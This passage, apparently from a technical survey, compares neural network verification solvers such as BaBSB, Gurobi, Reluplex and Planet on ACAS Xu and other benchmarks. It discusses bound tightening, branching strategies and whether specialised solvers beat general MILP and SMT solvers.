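The best result came from BaBSB, a solver that Bunel and colleagues wrote themselves. It solved 185 of the queries (98.40%) within one hour each. It uses Gurobi too, but only to solve linear programs, and controls the branching itself. It branches by cutting the range of one network input in half, rather than by fixing a neuron's phase. It chooses the input by quickly estimating how much each possible cut would improve the bound on the output. Then it recomputes every neuron's bounds for each half.

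Computing tighter bounds takes time. On a sample of 20 queries, BaBSB spent an average of 1.81 seconds per branch, while Gurobi's own MILP search spent 0.017 seconds. At those rates, Gurobi could explore over 400,000 branches in two hours and BaBSB about 4,000. BaBSB still solved more queries, because tighter bounds let it discard branches much earlier.

To find out which change mattered most, Bunel and colleagues tested a version that, like Planet, splits on phases and uses triangle constraints. It differs mainly in recomputing the bounds after every split, and it clearly outperformed Planet on the ACAS Xu queries. Splitting on inputs instead of phases added little by itself, but carefully choosing which input to split reduced the number of branches by another factor of ten.

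Recomputing bounds does not always make a solver faster. On Ehlers's 500 collision queries, most solvers finished all of them in about ten seconds, while the version that splits on phases and recomputes bounds was much slower. That network is shallow, so its initial bounds are already fairly tight. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, and loose bounds can get looser from one layer to the next. It also has only five inputs, which suits a method that splits input ranges. An image has hundreds of inputs, so halving the range of one pixel may change very little.

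Gurobi also gave wrong answers on the collision queries. When Bunel and colleagues used it to search for any input with an output of at most 0, it sometimes returned a false violation with an output of exactly 0. They attribute these errors to the large constants in the big-M encoding. The errors disappeared when they had Gurobi minimise the output and stop only at a negative value. With this objective and the better bounds, Gurobi solved all 500 queries correctly.

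They saw no wrong answers on the ACAS Xu queries. This makes it somewhat less likely that Gurobi's answers to the three queries it solved for Katz and colleagues were wrong, although the encodings were different.

Bunel and colleagues also built 27 queries on digit networks, changing one feature at a time, such as the number of inputs, the width of the layers or the margin by which the property holds. No solver settled more than half of them. All the solvers slowed down on wider networks and on small margins. Bunel and colleagues concluded that hard properties seem to be inherently hard, not just hard for a particular solver.

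### Does a network need its own solver?

Kuper and colleagues argued for building knowledge of ReLUs into the theory solver. They compared this to compilers for specialised programming languages, which can optimise a program better because they have information about what each operation is for. Reluplex, for example, can postpone splitting a ReLU because the ReLU is encoded as one constraint instead of a disjunction.

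The alternative explanation is that general MILP solvers were good enough and the encodings were poor. Gurobi's rise from last place to first in Ehlers's test and its lead over Reluplex on digit networks both support this. In both cases, a solver with no special treatment of ReLUs did at least as well as one designed for them.

But in these tests, the solver did not find the good bounds by itself. Ehlers, Fischetti and Jo, and Tjeng and colleagues all wrote code to compute them, using the fact that each layer of a network depends only on earlier ones. The results support Kuper and colleagues' view that knowledge of networks helps a great deal, but also show that this knowledge can help outside the theory solver. iSAT3, too, became much faster when its developers used their knowledge of the cart-pole problem to hide intermediate results.

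Supplying bounds before the search works well if they settle most of the ReLU phases. They did for most of the robustly trained image networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested on small input changes, but in the one with 500 ReLUs, most phases stayed undecided. On ACAS Xu, where the input ranges are often wide, also updating the bounds during the search gave the best results. BaBSB is specialised in that it updates bounds this way, but it still uses Gurobi for the linear programming.

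For SMT solvers, the case for specialisation is stronger but rests on less evidence. Yices received the same extra constraints as Planet and was still slower. Both solvers combine a SAT solver with linear programming, so the remaining difference must come from how they carry out the search, including exact arithmetic and clause length. This comparison covers only one SMT solver on one small network. Ehlers did not report results for Z3 with the added constraints, and did not test CVC4 or MathSAT.

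None of the four studies reran the eight ACAS Xu queries that Katz and colleagues used to compare the solvers, so we do not know how many of the 33 timeouts better bounds would have prevented.

### General solvers in later work

Specialised verifiers continued to use MILP solvers for part of the work. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes cutting planes, which are extra constraints, from a general MILP solver and adds them to a faster method for computing bounds that can run on graphics processors. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that does the branching itself and won the 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers.

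SMT solvers have also improved, but the networks in published tests remain small. The largest in the 2023 tests by Guidotti and colleagues had 64 ReLUs. These tests compared solvers, not encodings, so they don't show how much further MathSAT or cvc5 would get with bounds like those Ehlers gave to Yices.
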